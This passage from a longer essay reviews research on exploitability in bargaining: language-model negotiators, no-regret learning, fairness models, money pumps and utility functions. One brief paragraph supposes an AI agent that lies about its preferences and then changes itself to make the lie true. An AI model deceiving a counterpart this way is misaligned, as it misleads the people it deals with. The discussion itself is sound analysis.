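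### Exploitability scores for trained negotiators

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, with a penalty for being exploitable. To calculate the penalty, they let a pool of adversarial opponents play against the model. The exploitability score is the average of

(opponent's payoff) − (payoff from a fair split)

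over the opponents in the pool.

In one of the games, two players simultaneously demand slices of a ten-slice pie. Each gets what they demanded if the total is no more than ten, and otherwise both get nothing. The opponent pool consists of one player that demands 7 slices and one that demands 8. In the other game, the players divide books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. One adversary demands everything, and the other demands all the items of the two kinds it values most.

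The models first learned to imitate scripted strategies, and then practiced with the penalty. The table shows their exploitability scores, where lower is better.

| Game and model | Before training | After imitation | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie, Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Pie, Gemma | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Three kinds of item, Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Three kinds of item, Qwen | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.86 |

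Imitation made the models more exploitable in every case, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to the cooperative examples. The penalty then reduced the score in three cases, but only Qwen in the pie game ended up less exploitable than before any training. The main results include only the first and third rows. Qwen had trouble with the answer format in the game with three kinds of item, and Gemma's score in the pie game was already zero.

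The scores are hard to interpret as slices of pie. If a model always gave in, the two adversaries would get 7 and 8 slices, an average of 2.5 more than the fair share of 5. The score of 3.00 is higher, so the researchers must have used a different scale or baseline from the one they describe.

A low score also does not rule out exploitation by opponents outside the pool. Suppose a model refuses demands for 7 or 8 slices but accepts a demand for 6. Neither adversary gains anything, but an opponent who asks for 6 gets one slice more than the fair share every time. The average can also hide a successful adversary, because one opponent's gain of two slices cancels another's loss of two. Arumugam and colleagues say their score does not measure worst-case exploitability, which would require finding the opponent that gains the most.

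Training a model only to maximize its own payoff against such opponents would not solve the problem. Arumugam and colleagues point out that the best reply in the pie game is to demand whatever the opponent's last demand left. Against an opponent that always demands 7 slices, this earns 3 a round instead of none, but the opponent gets all 7 it demanded.

In the pie game, slices are both the resource and the assigned payoff, so the two measures agree. They can disagree in the other game, as they did over Ben's apples and pears. Suppose an adversary values the one book at 4, the one hat at 5 and each of the four balls at 1. If it gets the book and the hat, it has only two of the six items but 9 of the 13 units of value. The adversary that demands everything has taken too much by either measure.

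### Language models bargaining for money

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares 216 people with language models and specially written programs in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, but each player has a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns proposing trades. The human players were paid the increase in the value of their chips.

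The programs, called Bayesian agents, estimate the other players' valuations from the trades those players accept and refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected gain. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024 and far behind current models. Qian and colleagues gave the software agents the same starting conditions as the people and compared each group's total gain with the largest gain possible.

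| Players | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

People and GPT-4o gained similar amounts in different ways. People mostly offered as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have brought them little profit or a loss. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused.

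The researchers never mixed the groups, so these results do not show that Bayesian agents would exploit people or language models. The Bayesian agents made their profitable trades with each other, and the totals measure the group's gains from trading. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent could take advantage of the models' concessions, but they did not test this.

Like the number of pieces of fruit, the number of chips is a poor measure of who gains from a trade. Dollars are a better measure because each player's private value is in dollars, but they may not capture everything people wanted. In a survey after the game, 112 responses mentioned maximizing profit and 56 mentioned collaboration, including a wish to be fair. A person who turned down a profitable but lopsided trade may have preferred not to make it.

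*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated bargaining over a single item. The seller has a private production cost, and the buyer has a private budget. If they agree, the seller earns the price minus the cost, and the buyer earns the budget minus the price. Both payoffs are amounts of money, so the choice between the two measures makes no difference.

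Liu and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions, such as telling a model to be cunning, desperate or fair. None worked best against every opponent, and Liu and colleagues prove that no bargaining policy could. For instance, a buyer does best against a desperate seller by offering barely more than the seller's cost, but a seller who insists on half the gains would reject that offer, leaving the buyer with nothing. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times and could see the record of earlier rounds, their results usually did not improve.

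Liu and colleagues got better results by having a second model imitate the opponent. Before each move, the negotiator considers several offers, simulates how the opponent would respond to each, and chooses the most profitable. This helps it adapt to opponents with fixed habits, but a stubborn opponent may benefit from that adaptation too.

### Bargaining over ten terms of a sale

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car. The contract has ten terms, including price, model, interior, warranty and delivery time. In every negotiation, the buyer and seller get new random weights for how much each term matters to them. Each side's utility ranges from 0, for the worst permitted contract, to 1, for its ideal contract.

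In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A skilled negotiator could use the list to trade things it cares little about for things it wants. The table shows the average results for Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, over 100 negotiations per condition. These averages appear to include only negotiations that ended in a deal, so the last column gives recalculated averages that count each failure as 0.

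| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal | Buyer and seller, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 and 0.39 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 and 0.39 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 and 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 and 0.36 |

Giving the seller information about the buyer raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. If failed negotiations are counted, the seller's utility still falls, but the buyer's no longer rises. There were nine more failures in 100 negotiations, an increase that could be due to chance.

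The models understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities in their reasoning with over 70 percent accuracy. But informed sellers mostly used what they knew to accommodate the buyer, and got little in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to plan an exchange before each offer, naming something to give up and something to ask for. Deals did not become more efficient, and the rate at which informed negotiators failed to agree rose from 13 to 20 percent.

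Looking only at the price would miss most of the buyer's advantage. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Price made up only 17 percent of the buyer's utility, and sellers who conceded the model or interior got about the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Measuring these concessions in money would require a market value for each term.

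The utility scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on which outcomes the scale covers, so a buyer's 0.650 and a seller's 0.446 do not show that the buyer did better. Comparing sellers across conditions only partly avoids this problem, because the random weights create many types of seller, and averaging their scores treats the distance from worst to best contract as equally important to all of them.

### Learning algorithms that opponents cannot manipulate

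Computer scientists have studied how to protect a learning agent when its opponent's utility function is unknown. Their usual starting point is regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned on average if it had repeated the single best action in every round. A no-regret algorithm makes this difference shrink toward zero over time, whatever the opponent does. Calculating regret requires the agent's payoffs but not the opponent's.

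*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) explains that an opponent can manipulate many standard no-regret algorithms by changing its behavior over time. In one repeated auction, the seller can take a bidder's entire gain this way.

A stronger condition, no swap regret, prevents this. An agent meets it if it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent of such an agent cannot average more than the opponent's Stackelberg value in the long run. The Stackelberg value is what the opponent could get by openly committing to the best fixed strategy and letting the agent respond in its own interest.

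In bargaining, the Stackelberg value may already be very unfair. Suppose a proposer in a $10 ultimatum game always offers $1. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that any reasonable learning algorithm will learn the best response to an opponent that never changes. The responder therefore learns to accept $1, and the proposer gets $9 a round. The theorem doesn't protect the responder, because $9 is the most the proposer could have hoped to get.

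A responder who considers $5 fair and follows the acceptance-probability rule would accept this offer slightly less than 5/9 of the time. She would earn about 55 cents a round instead of the $1 she could have earned, so her regret would be about 45 cents a round for as long as the game lasted. No algorithm can both satisfy Yudkowsky's criterion in this game and have no regret against a proposer who never changes. The method that Liu and colleagues adapted for language models has no regret in its original version, for simple games, so that version cannot satisfy the criterion here.

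*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) defines protection against manipulation without specifying what the opponent wants. Learners are non-manipulable if an opponent, whatever its utility function, gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy instead of committing to a fixed one. The definition uses the opponent's own utility function to compare these two ways of playing, so it requires neither a common scale nor a resource. With a single learner, the no-regret algorithms that satisfy the definition are exactly those with no swap regret.

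One definition can cover every utility function because the opponent's average utility is a weighted sum of how often each combination of actions occurs in the long run. The learners' algorithms determine the set of frequencies the opponent can choose from, and some corner of that set is always best for it. If the opponent can reach each corner with a fixed strategy, it has no reason to vary its play, whatever weights it uses. This assumes that utility adds up from round to round, so it doesn't cover an opponent that needs a certain total by the end of the game, like Bernoulli's prisoner.

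Collina and colleagues mainly study several learners facing one opponent, such as sellers on a marketplace whose owner's profits are secret. The owner may be able to manipulate the sellers even if each seller's algorithm has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers use them, but the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable, using a game in which the opponent can earn as much as either of two learners would gain by changing its action. The learners can hold the opponent to zero only by playing a Nash equilibrium. A fast general method of protecting learners would therefore also find approximate equilibria quickly, and most computer scientists think no fast method of finding them exists.

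A learner that accepts some regret can do better against a stubborn opponent. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, consider a learner that knows the possible opponent types and how likely each one is. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the opponent then chooses the response that is best for itself. The learner aims to maximize its own utility, either on average or against the type that is worst for it, so it never has to add up the utilities of different opponents.

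Suppose Ana sets a limit for each type of Ben, equal to the utility that type would get at her fair point. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that deciding whether any algorithm can keep every type within its limit is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect a fast method that works in all cases. The problem is manageable if either the game or the number of types is small. In a large negotiation with many types, Ana may therefore be unable to work out whether she can avoid exploitation, even if she knows every type's utility function.

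### What assigned payoffs can show

Qian and colleagues programmed their Bayesian agents to choose the proposal with the highest expected payoff. A language model only receives its payoffs as part of its instructions, and may not act on them consistently. In the car negotiations, the final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side was supposed to care about price.

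This means the experiment cannot show which utility function the accommodating sellers were acting on. They may have been trying to maximize their assigned utility but bargained badly. Or their training may have given them a tendency to please the other side. In that case, a utility function inferred from their choices would give agreement more weight than the assigned one does, and a seller that made large concessions might have done well by it.

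The distinction may not matter to a company that uses such an agent, because the company's own preferences determine whether the agent did well, as with a hired negotiator. If the assigned payoffs describe what the two companies want, they show how much one company loses when its agent gives in and whether the other has a reason to deploy a tougher agent next time.

None of these experiments tests whether money is the right measure when opponents value it differently. Researchers could test this by having Ana follow the money rule against agents with different utility functions for money, and recording both the dollars and the utility that each agent gets by insisting. They would first have to check that the agents have their assigned preferences, for example by offering each one a choice between $40 for certain and a two-thirds chance of $60. An agent with the square-root utility function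 should take the $40, and one with the squared function should gamble.

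## What the argument implies for utility-based accounts of preferences

Besides arguing that Ana should count dollars, the 2018 follow-up questions the standard view that an agent has a utility function and a separate decision theory, which is its rule for choosing actions given what it wants. The paper offers Ana's behavior as evidence that there may be no principled way to separate the two.

Ana's claim to $60 looks like a value, but her refusal to let Ben profit from a larger claim is harder to classify. It may not be a value, since she may have nothing against Ben having another $20 and may refuse only so that unfair demands don't pay. But it is also hard to explain as maximization, because once Ben has made his demand, she gets less money by refusing than by accepting. The author grants that wanting everyone to get something differs from insisting on fairness for tactical reasons, but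 thinks the difference is smaller than it appears.

The puzzle goes back to *Conceptual problems with utility functions*. Game theorists treat the payoffs of a game as utilities, and a utility function is supposed to include everything an agent values. If two people split $10 evenly because they value fairness, the dollar amounts are not their real payoffs, and they are not playing a true ultimatum game. The essay questions whether a true ultimatum game exists. Once the payoffs include all the players' values, the players have no values left to help them choose among the Pareto-optimal outcomes, but they still have to act. It concludes that human values are partly a way of making decisions, so a function that ranks states of the world cannot capture all of them.

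One commenter objected that the ultimatum game is hard because each player's best strategy depends on the other's, whatever they value. Another pointed out that the outcome also depends on how well the players can model each other, which people don't usually count as a value. This is a serious gap in the argument. If Ana is confident that Ben will accept $30, she can maximize her income without considering fairness. The payoffs may therefore fail to determine her choice because they leave out her beliefs rather than some of her values.

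### Writing fairness into the utility function

If Ana cares about fairness, the obvious reply is to include it in her utility function. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, did this while keeping the assumption that people are rational. If a player gets x dollars and the other player gets y, the player's utility is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

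Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. A responder with α = 1 would get a utility of 2 − (8 − 2) = −4 from accepting $2 out of $10. Refusing gives a utility of 0, so this responder refuses. An offer of $4 has a utility of 2, so the responder accepts it.

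Ana would rather she and Ben each get $40 than get $40 herself while Ben gets $60. The formula can represent this preference because it gives the equal outcome a utility of 40 and the unequal one a utility of 40 − 20α, which is lower for any positive α.

But the way it represents this preference also applies when no one has made an unfair demand. Suppose each partner has $40 and a stranger gives Ben another $20. If α = 1, Ana would pay up to $10 to destroy the gift. If she only wanted to discourage unfair demands, she would pay nothing, because the gift doesn't reward a demand.

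The formula also gives her no reason to randomize. The expected utility of a mixture of two options lies between their utilities, so an expected-utility maximizer never prefers the mixture to both of them. When Ben demands $60, Ana always accepts if α is below 2 and always refuses if it is above 2. Accepting slightly less than two thirds of the time makes sense only as a policy that affects what Ben demands. Since the formula uses only the final amounts, it also cannot explain why people's responses to an $8 and $2 split depend on what else the proposer could have offered.

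Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, dealt with that problem by letting utility depend on beliefs. Rabin measures a player's kindness by

(what the other gets − the equitable payoff) / (the most the other could get − the least the other could get).

The player calculates all of these amounts given what she believes the other is doing. The equitable payoff is halfway between the other's highest and lowest payoffs among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. The player's utility is then

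own material payoff + the other's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

To judge her opponent's kindness, a player has to consider what her opponent believes she will do. She gains utility by being kind to someone who is trying to be kind to her, or unkind to someone who is trying to hurt her.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Suppose a point is worth m units of material payoff, and both players expect cooperation. If Ana cooperates, Ben gets 3 points instead of 0, so her kindness is (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5. If she defects, it is −0.5. Ben's kindness is also 0.5, so cooperating gives her a utility of 3m + 0.75 and defecting gives her 5m + 0.25. She therefore cooperates only if m is less than 0.25.

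More generally, *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* shows that the equilibria are roughly the outcomes in which the players either both help or both hurt each other as much as possible when stakes are small, and roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria when stakes are large.

Rabin's approach gives up the idea that utility depends only on outcomes, because the utility of a division also depends on what the players believe about each other. It also makes punishment a poor defense when stakes are high. Under his formula, nobody sacrifices more than one unit of material payoff to punish an opponent. If a unit is $10, a responder would always accept $1,000 out of $1 million. Under the acceptance-probability rule, a responder who considers an equal split fair would refuse that offer about half the time.

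Both models start from material payoffs, so anyone who uses them to defend utility functions already accepts the follow-up's claim that the concept of a resource is necessary.

A more flexible approach is to describe the outcomes in more detail. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses supposed counterexamples to expected utility theory, including a mother who, for the sake of fairness, would rather toss a coin than choose which of her children gets a treat. The theory seems to rule out this kind of preference for a mixture. Schwarz notes that people who propose such examples generally assume that utility depends only on material goods. If getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one, the mother can be maximizing expected utility. Similarly, Ana could assign different utilities to giving Ben $60 under a policy that rewards his demand and under one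 that doesn't.

This approach always works, because any behavior maximizes a utility function that assigns a positive number to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else (Bales 2023, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*). We therefore learn little about why Ana refuses by finding a utility function that fits her refusals. To predict whether she would also destroy the stranger's gift, we have to restrict what her utility function may depend on.

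### Deriving inexploitability from the choice of a policy

Perhaps Ana doesn't value fairness and cares only about her own money. Suppose she chooses a policy before meeting Ben, knowing that it will influence his demands. Her average income may then be highest if she accepts large demands some of the time, which could explain why she randomizes. Her refusals would come from her decision theory, and her utility function would be simple.

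However, this reply doesn't explain why Ana considers $40 fair for Ben. If Ben will always make the lowest offer her policy accepts, a money-maximizing Ana should refuse everything below $99. She has a reason to be more moderate only if some opponents would not give in.

Her best strategy therefore depends on whom she expects to meet. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that no way of bargaining is more effective than another until one specifies a distribution of opponents. According to the abstract of *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Kadane and Larkey make a more general version of this point. Expected utility theory determines the best action given a player's beliefs about the others, but does not determine what those beliefs should be.

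Ana also needs to know how her opponents came to have their preferences. Suppose half of them sincerely claim $60 and the rest are content with $40. If she always accepts, she averages $50 per negotiation. If she accepts the larger claims only two thirds of the time, she averages $43.33. She should always accept, as long as her choices don't affect what future opponents want.

Now suppose partners copy whoever earned more. If Ana always gives in, 80 percent of the next generation claim $60, and everyone does after that. Her average falls to $44 and then to $40. Under the stricter policy, both kinds of partner earn $40 on average, so their proportions don't change and she still averages $43.33. If each generation has the same number of negotiations, the stricter policy earns more in total only from the fifth generation onward. If Ana cares only about her first few partners, she should still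 give in, even though she feels the same about money and still chooses the most profitable policy.

Inexploitability can thus follow from maximization, but only with assumptions about where other people's utility functions come from. The follow-up is right that the two are not equivalent.

The suggestion that agents can avoid exploitation by adopting a better decision theory also requires a definition of "better". Supporters of some theories argue that agents who follow them "win", for example by cooperating with agents who reason similarly. DiGiovanni asks what winning means in practice. It could mean acquiring more resources, but DiGiovanni has not heard a compelling argument that these agents would do so, since agents with ordinary decision theories can often get the same benefits by making commitments in advance. It could also mean that intelligent agents would endorse the theory on reflection,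 but there is no neutral measure for showing that they would be right. Comparing decision theories by how much money their users make avoids this problem, but makes the comparison depend on a resource.

### Treating games as a separate subject

A commenter on the follow-up thought its author was objecting to an unusual view. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI agents, hoped to derive behavior in games from the principles that govern a single agent. Most game theorists don't expect to do this, and study games with several players as a separate subject. The commenter thought the author had in effect accepted their approach. The author called this fair enough, but did not know the other approaches well enough to judge them.

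The concession narrows the dispute. The earlier essay had already allowed that maximizing a utility function might be an adequate account of an agent alone in the world. If game theorists never expected such an account to determine how Ana and Ben divide $100, its failure to do so doesn't refute game theory.

But the commenter's reply doesn't provide the missing answer. Some researchers have tried to connect the two subjects by modeling players who reason about each other as they do about everything else. In one such model, the players reach a Nash equilibrium, but that doesn't single out one division of the money, so Ana still needs another reason to choose a particular division.

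### Money pumps and measuring sticks

People who think that capable agents must have utility functions often appeal to a different kind of exploitation. Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to exchange it for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. The agent ends up with an apple again but has lost three cents. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

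The argument combines money pumps with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
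- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is combined with the same chance of some third option.

If agents that violate these conditions are open to a sure loss, and capable agents avoid sure losses, then capable agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.

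The AI researcher John Wentworth points out that this reasoning assumes something that works like money, which he calls a measuring stick of utility. The agent must want more of it, all else being equal, and separate payments must add up. If the fruit trader made the same exchanges for free, it might just enjoy variety. If it pays for them, an observer can conclude that it either has no utility function over fruit alone or doesn't always prefer more money.

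The best-known argument for utility functions thus relies on the concept that, according to the follow-up, utility functions lack. But the two arguments use it differently. In a money pump, the resource has to matter to the agent who loses it, whereas in the bargaining example, Ana counts what Ben takes, which might matter much more to one possible Ben than to another.

Wentworth also asks how to recognize a resource when nobody has identified one in advance. For example, what program could find the resources in a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics? Money and energy are useful for many different goals, which suggests looking for other things with that property, but Wentworth considers this an intuition that still needs a mathematical formulation.

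Several commenters worried that people value each additional dollar less than the last. One replied that a measuring stick doesn't have to be proportional to utility, as long as agents can trade the resource and never prefer less of it. This is a good answer for money pumps with certain payments, because an agent that wants money is worse off after losing three cents for nothing, however much it values each cent. It is less helpful to Ana when she randomizes. If Ben's utility is the square of his money, he always wants more money, but the money rule still fails to deter him.

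Another commenter observed that an agent benefits only from resources it controls, since resources in an enemy's hands may harm it. Counting resources therefore requires knowing who controls them. A third commenter asked whether someone with great skill and no possessions has resources. The same question arises if Ben gets $40 and valuable experience from a project with Ana, since dollars measure only part of what he gained.

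### Avoiding sure losses without a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that even with a measuring stick, avoiding sure losses does not require a utility function. In 2023 Thornley examined the theorems cited for the opposite view and found that none of them supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is about the four conditions, not losses. Other theorems assume completeness.

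Completeness rules out some preferences that people may have. In Thornley's example, a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case Thornley says they have a preferential gap.

A gap can lead to a loss. Suppose a person who has the egg and a dollar trades them for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the person would keep the album. If they know in advance what trades will be available and can plan ahead, this policy never requires them to act against a preference. They can avoid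 sure losses of this kind even though no utility function represents their preferences. A footnote in *Absolutist AI* (2023) similarly notes that agents with incomplete preferences may choose a strategy that is worse by their own standards, but don't have to.

One critic replied with a short theorem showing that if nobody can pump money from an agent, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it doesn't show that the agent's preferences must be complete. They largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left an assumption unstated.

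In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reply. They imagine sharing a pizza and exchanging it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they must exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, Wentworth vetoes the first exchange and Lorell the second. They could agree in advance to give up both vetoes, which would leave each of them 1 unit better off than with mushroom. If one kind of exchange is more common than the other, they can randomize when the vetoes apply, so that they end up with anchovy no more often than before. The pair then acts as though it has complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude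 that groups and agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

Thornley answered that the veto rule, not incomplete preferences, causes the loss. An agent that looks ahead would accept anchovy because it leads to pepperoni. An agent that cannot look ahead would not know what it was missing and would have no reason to change. A designer who can look ahead might still change the agent's preferences, but this is a weaker conclusion. One commenter suspected that Thornley's policy would gradually fill in an agent's missing preferences anyway, with each choice it made.

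Wentworth and Lorell say that once all contracts are possible, the parties still face a bargaining problem, which they might fail to solve. Their argument therefore cannot show that two bargainers, such as Ana and Ben, will come to act like a single utility maximizer unless the two can already agree on how to divide the gains. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that both sides have the same beliefs about future offers.

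Bales questions the inference to utility maximization on other grounds. Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one percent chance of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a chance a billion times smaller. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss. (Bales suspects, unlike Thornley, that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is to predict behavior.)

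Successful agents don't always avoid money pumps either. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Companies keep the procedure, presumably because few people exploit it or it has other advantages. Consistency also takes effort that an agent could put to better use, such as understanding the market. Bales concludes only that the threat of exploitation pushes agents toward behaving like utility maximizers, especially where someone is likely to exploit them.

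### Exploitation of consistent agents

An agent can be immune to money pumps and still be a poor bargainer. Bales notes that people usually take advantage of others through economic power, threats or deception, and that consistent preferences offer no protection against these. A responder who accepts $1 out of $10 may satisfy all four conditions. She gains a dollar, while the victim of a money pump ends up with less than they started with.

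A money pump leaves the agent with something worse, by its own standards, than an option it could have kept, whereas exploitation in bargaining is measured against the agent's fair point. A money pump doesn't depend on an opponent's preferences, and a series of accidents could have the same effect.

Conversely, Ana might have circular preferences among fruits and lose money on every trip to the market, but still refuse unfair divisions of cash often enough to deter Ben from proposing them. Each refusal forgoes some money, but an observer can't tell whether her policy loses money overall without knowing how it affects the offers she receives. A theorem about sure losses in individual trades therefore cannot establish how she should bargain.

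### Combining two agents into one

Ana and Ben could create a single agent to decide for both of them instead of bargaining over each division. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible conditions, a group that maximizes expected utility must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an example in which maximizing such a sum seems to go wrong. Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get. The combined agent gives all the cake to the person whose utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give all the cake to either of them.

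Alice and Bob might toss a coin, but a combined agent that maximizes expected utility cannot strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes. Ngo adds that whoever loses the toss has a reason to back out. Alice and Bob might want their new agent to value a fair division, but a weighted sum of their original utilities cannot include that value.

One commenter thought the example failed to take linear utility seriously. With linear utility, Alice and Bob care only about how much cake they can expect to get. If the whole cake goes to whichever of them can be supplied more cheaply, and each is equally likely to be that person, both can expect slightly more than half a cake's worth beforehand. If they valued each additional slice less than the last, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities could also divide the cake. With square-root utilities, weights of 0.55 for Alice and 0.45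 for Bob give her about 60 percent. Ngo accepted these points but replied that the solutions depend on idealized bargaining.

The square-root case shows that a weighted sum need not give everything to one person. But the 60/40 division comes from the weights, so Alice and Bob have to agree on the weights first, and they may disagree about those just as Ana and Ben disagree about the money.

Another commenter argued that any merger without waste must maximize some weighted sum, with coin tosses where necessary. Ngo answered that such a merger may require giving power over both members to one of them, who would then have little reason to respect the other's interests. Ngo prefers to look for procedures that each side does best by following, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

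Ngo also describes an agent that demands more cake because it gets very angry without it. If others respond to its actual preferences, an agent that was lying about its anger might change itself to make the claim true. The bargaining procedure then affects the bargainers' utility functions, so Ana cannot treat Ben's as fixed when choosing the best policy for dealing with him. One proposed defense is to find out what the other agent originally wanted by examining how it was trained.

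### Preferences inferred from language models

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven language models between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the functions correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. But the models' preferences did not reliably work as incentives in other tasks.

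*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices among investments were highly transitive and that all models preferred more money to less. However, the models often treated identical portfolios differently when the labels or order changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

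These results matter to a bargainer who wants to set a limit for each opponent type. If a model's attitude to a gamble depends on how Ana words her offer, a limit that deters the model from insisting in one negotiation may fail in the next. Ana would still know how many dollars the model received, but she could not be sure that the money rule made insisting unattractive to it.

### Wrong or incomplete

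The resource argument supports the view that utility functions are incomplete for this purpose, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong way to describe an agent. Ana can count Ben's dollars and still have a utility function, and so can every possible Ben. Besides the dollar amounts, she needs a fair point and some idea of how opponents' demands arise. Expected utility theory lets her use all of this information but doesn't supply it.

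Showing that Ana has no utility function would require different evidence, such as a lack of preference between two options that persists when a dollar is added to one of them. Thornley's argument shows that a capable agent could have such gaps in its preferences, but not that Ana does. Her treatment of Ben would be just as puzzling if her preferences were complete.

The claim that values and decision rules cannot be separated is harder to assess. Ana's refusals in a single game could come from a dislike of inequality or from a policy she adopted to earn more. Her behavior in other situations can help to distinguish the two. If she also refuses offers that a computer chose at random, or pays to destroy the stranger's gift, a dislike of inequality is the better explanation. People's responses to random offers suggest that many have both motives.

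Sometimes the answer also depends on whose perspective we take. In the evolutionary models, a vengeful responder wants revenge for its own sake, but that desire spread because of its effect on material payoffs. Revenge is therefore a value to the individual, but works like a strategy to someone explaining the population. The author's doubts are most convincing here, because nothing about the responder's choices makes either description the only correct one. Both descriptions can still use a utility function, though.

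The author also doubted that inexploitability is a much simpler idea than ordinary fairness, and the attempts to derive it support that doubt. "Accept $40 or more" is a complete instruction for Ana, but a policy that keeps Ben from gaining by insisting requires a fair point, a list of the people Ben might be, and a way to measure what each of them gains.
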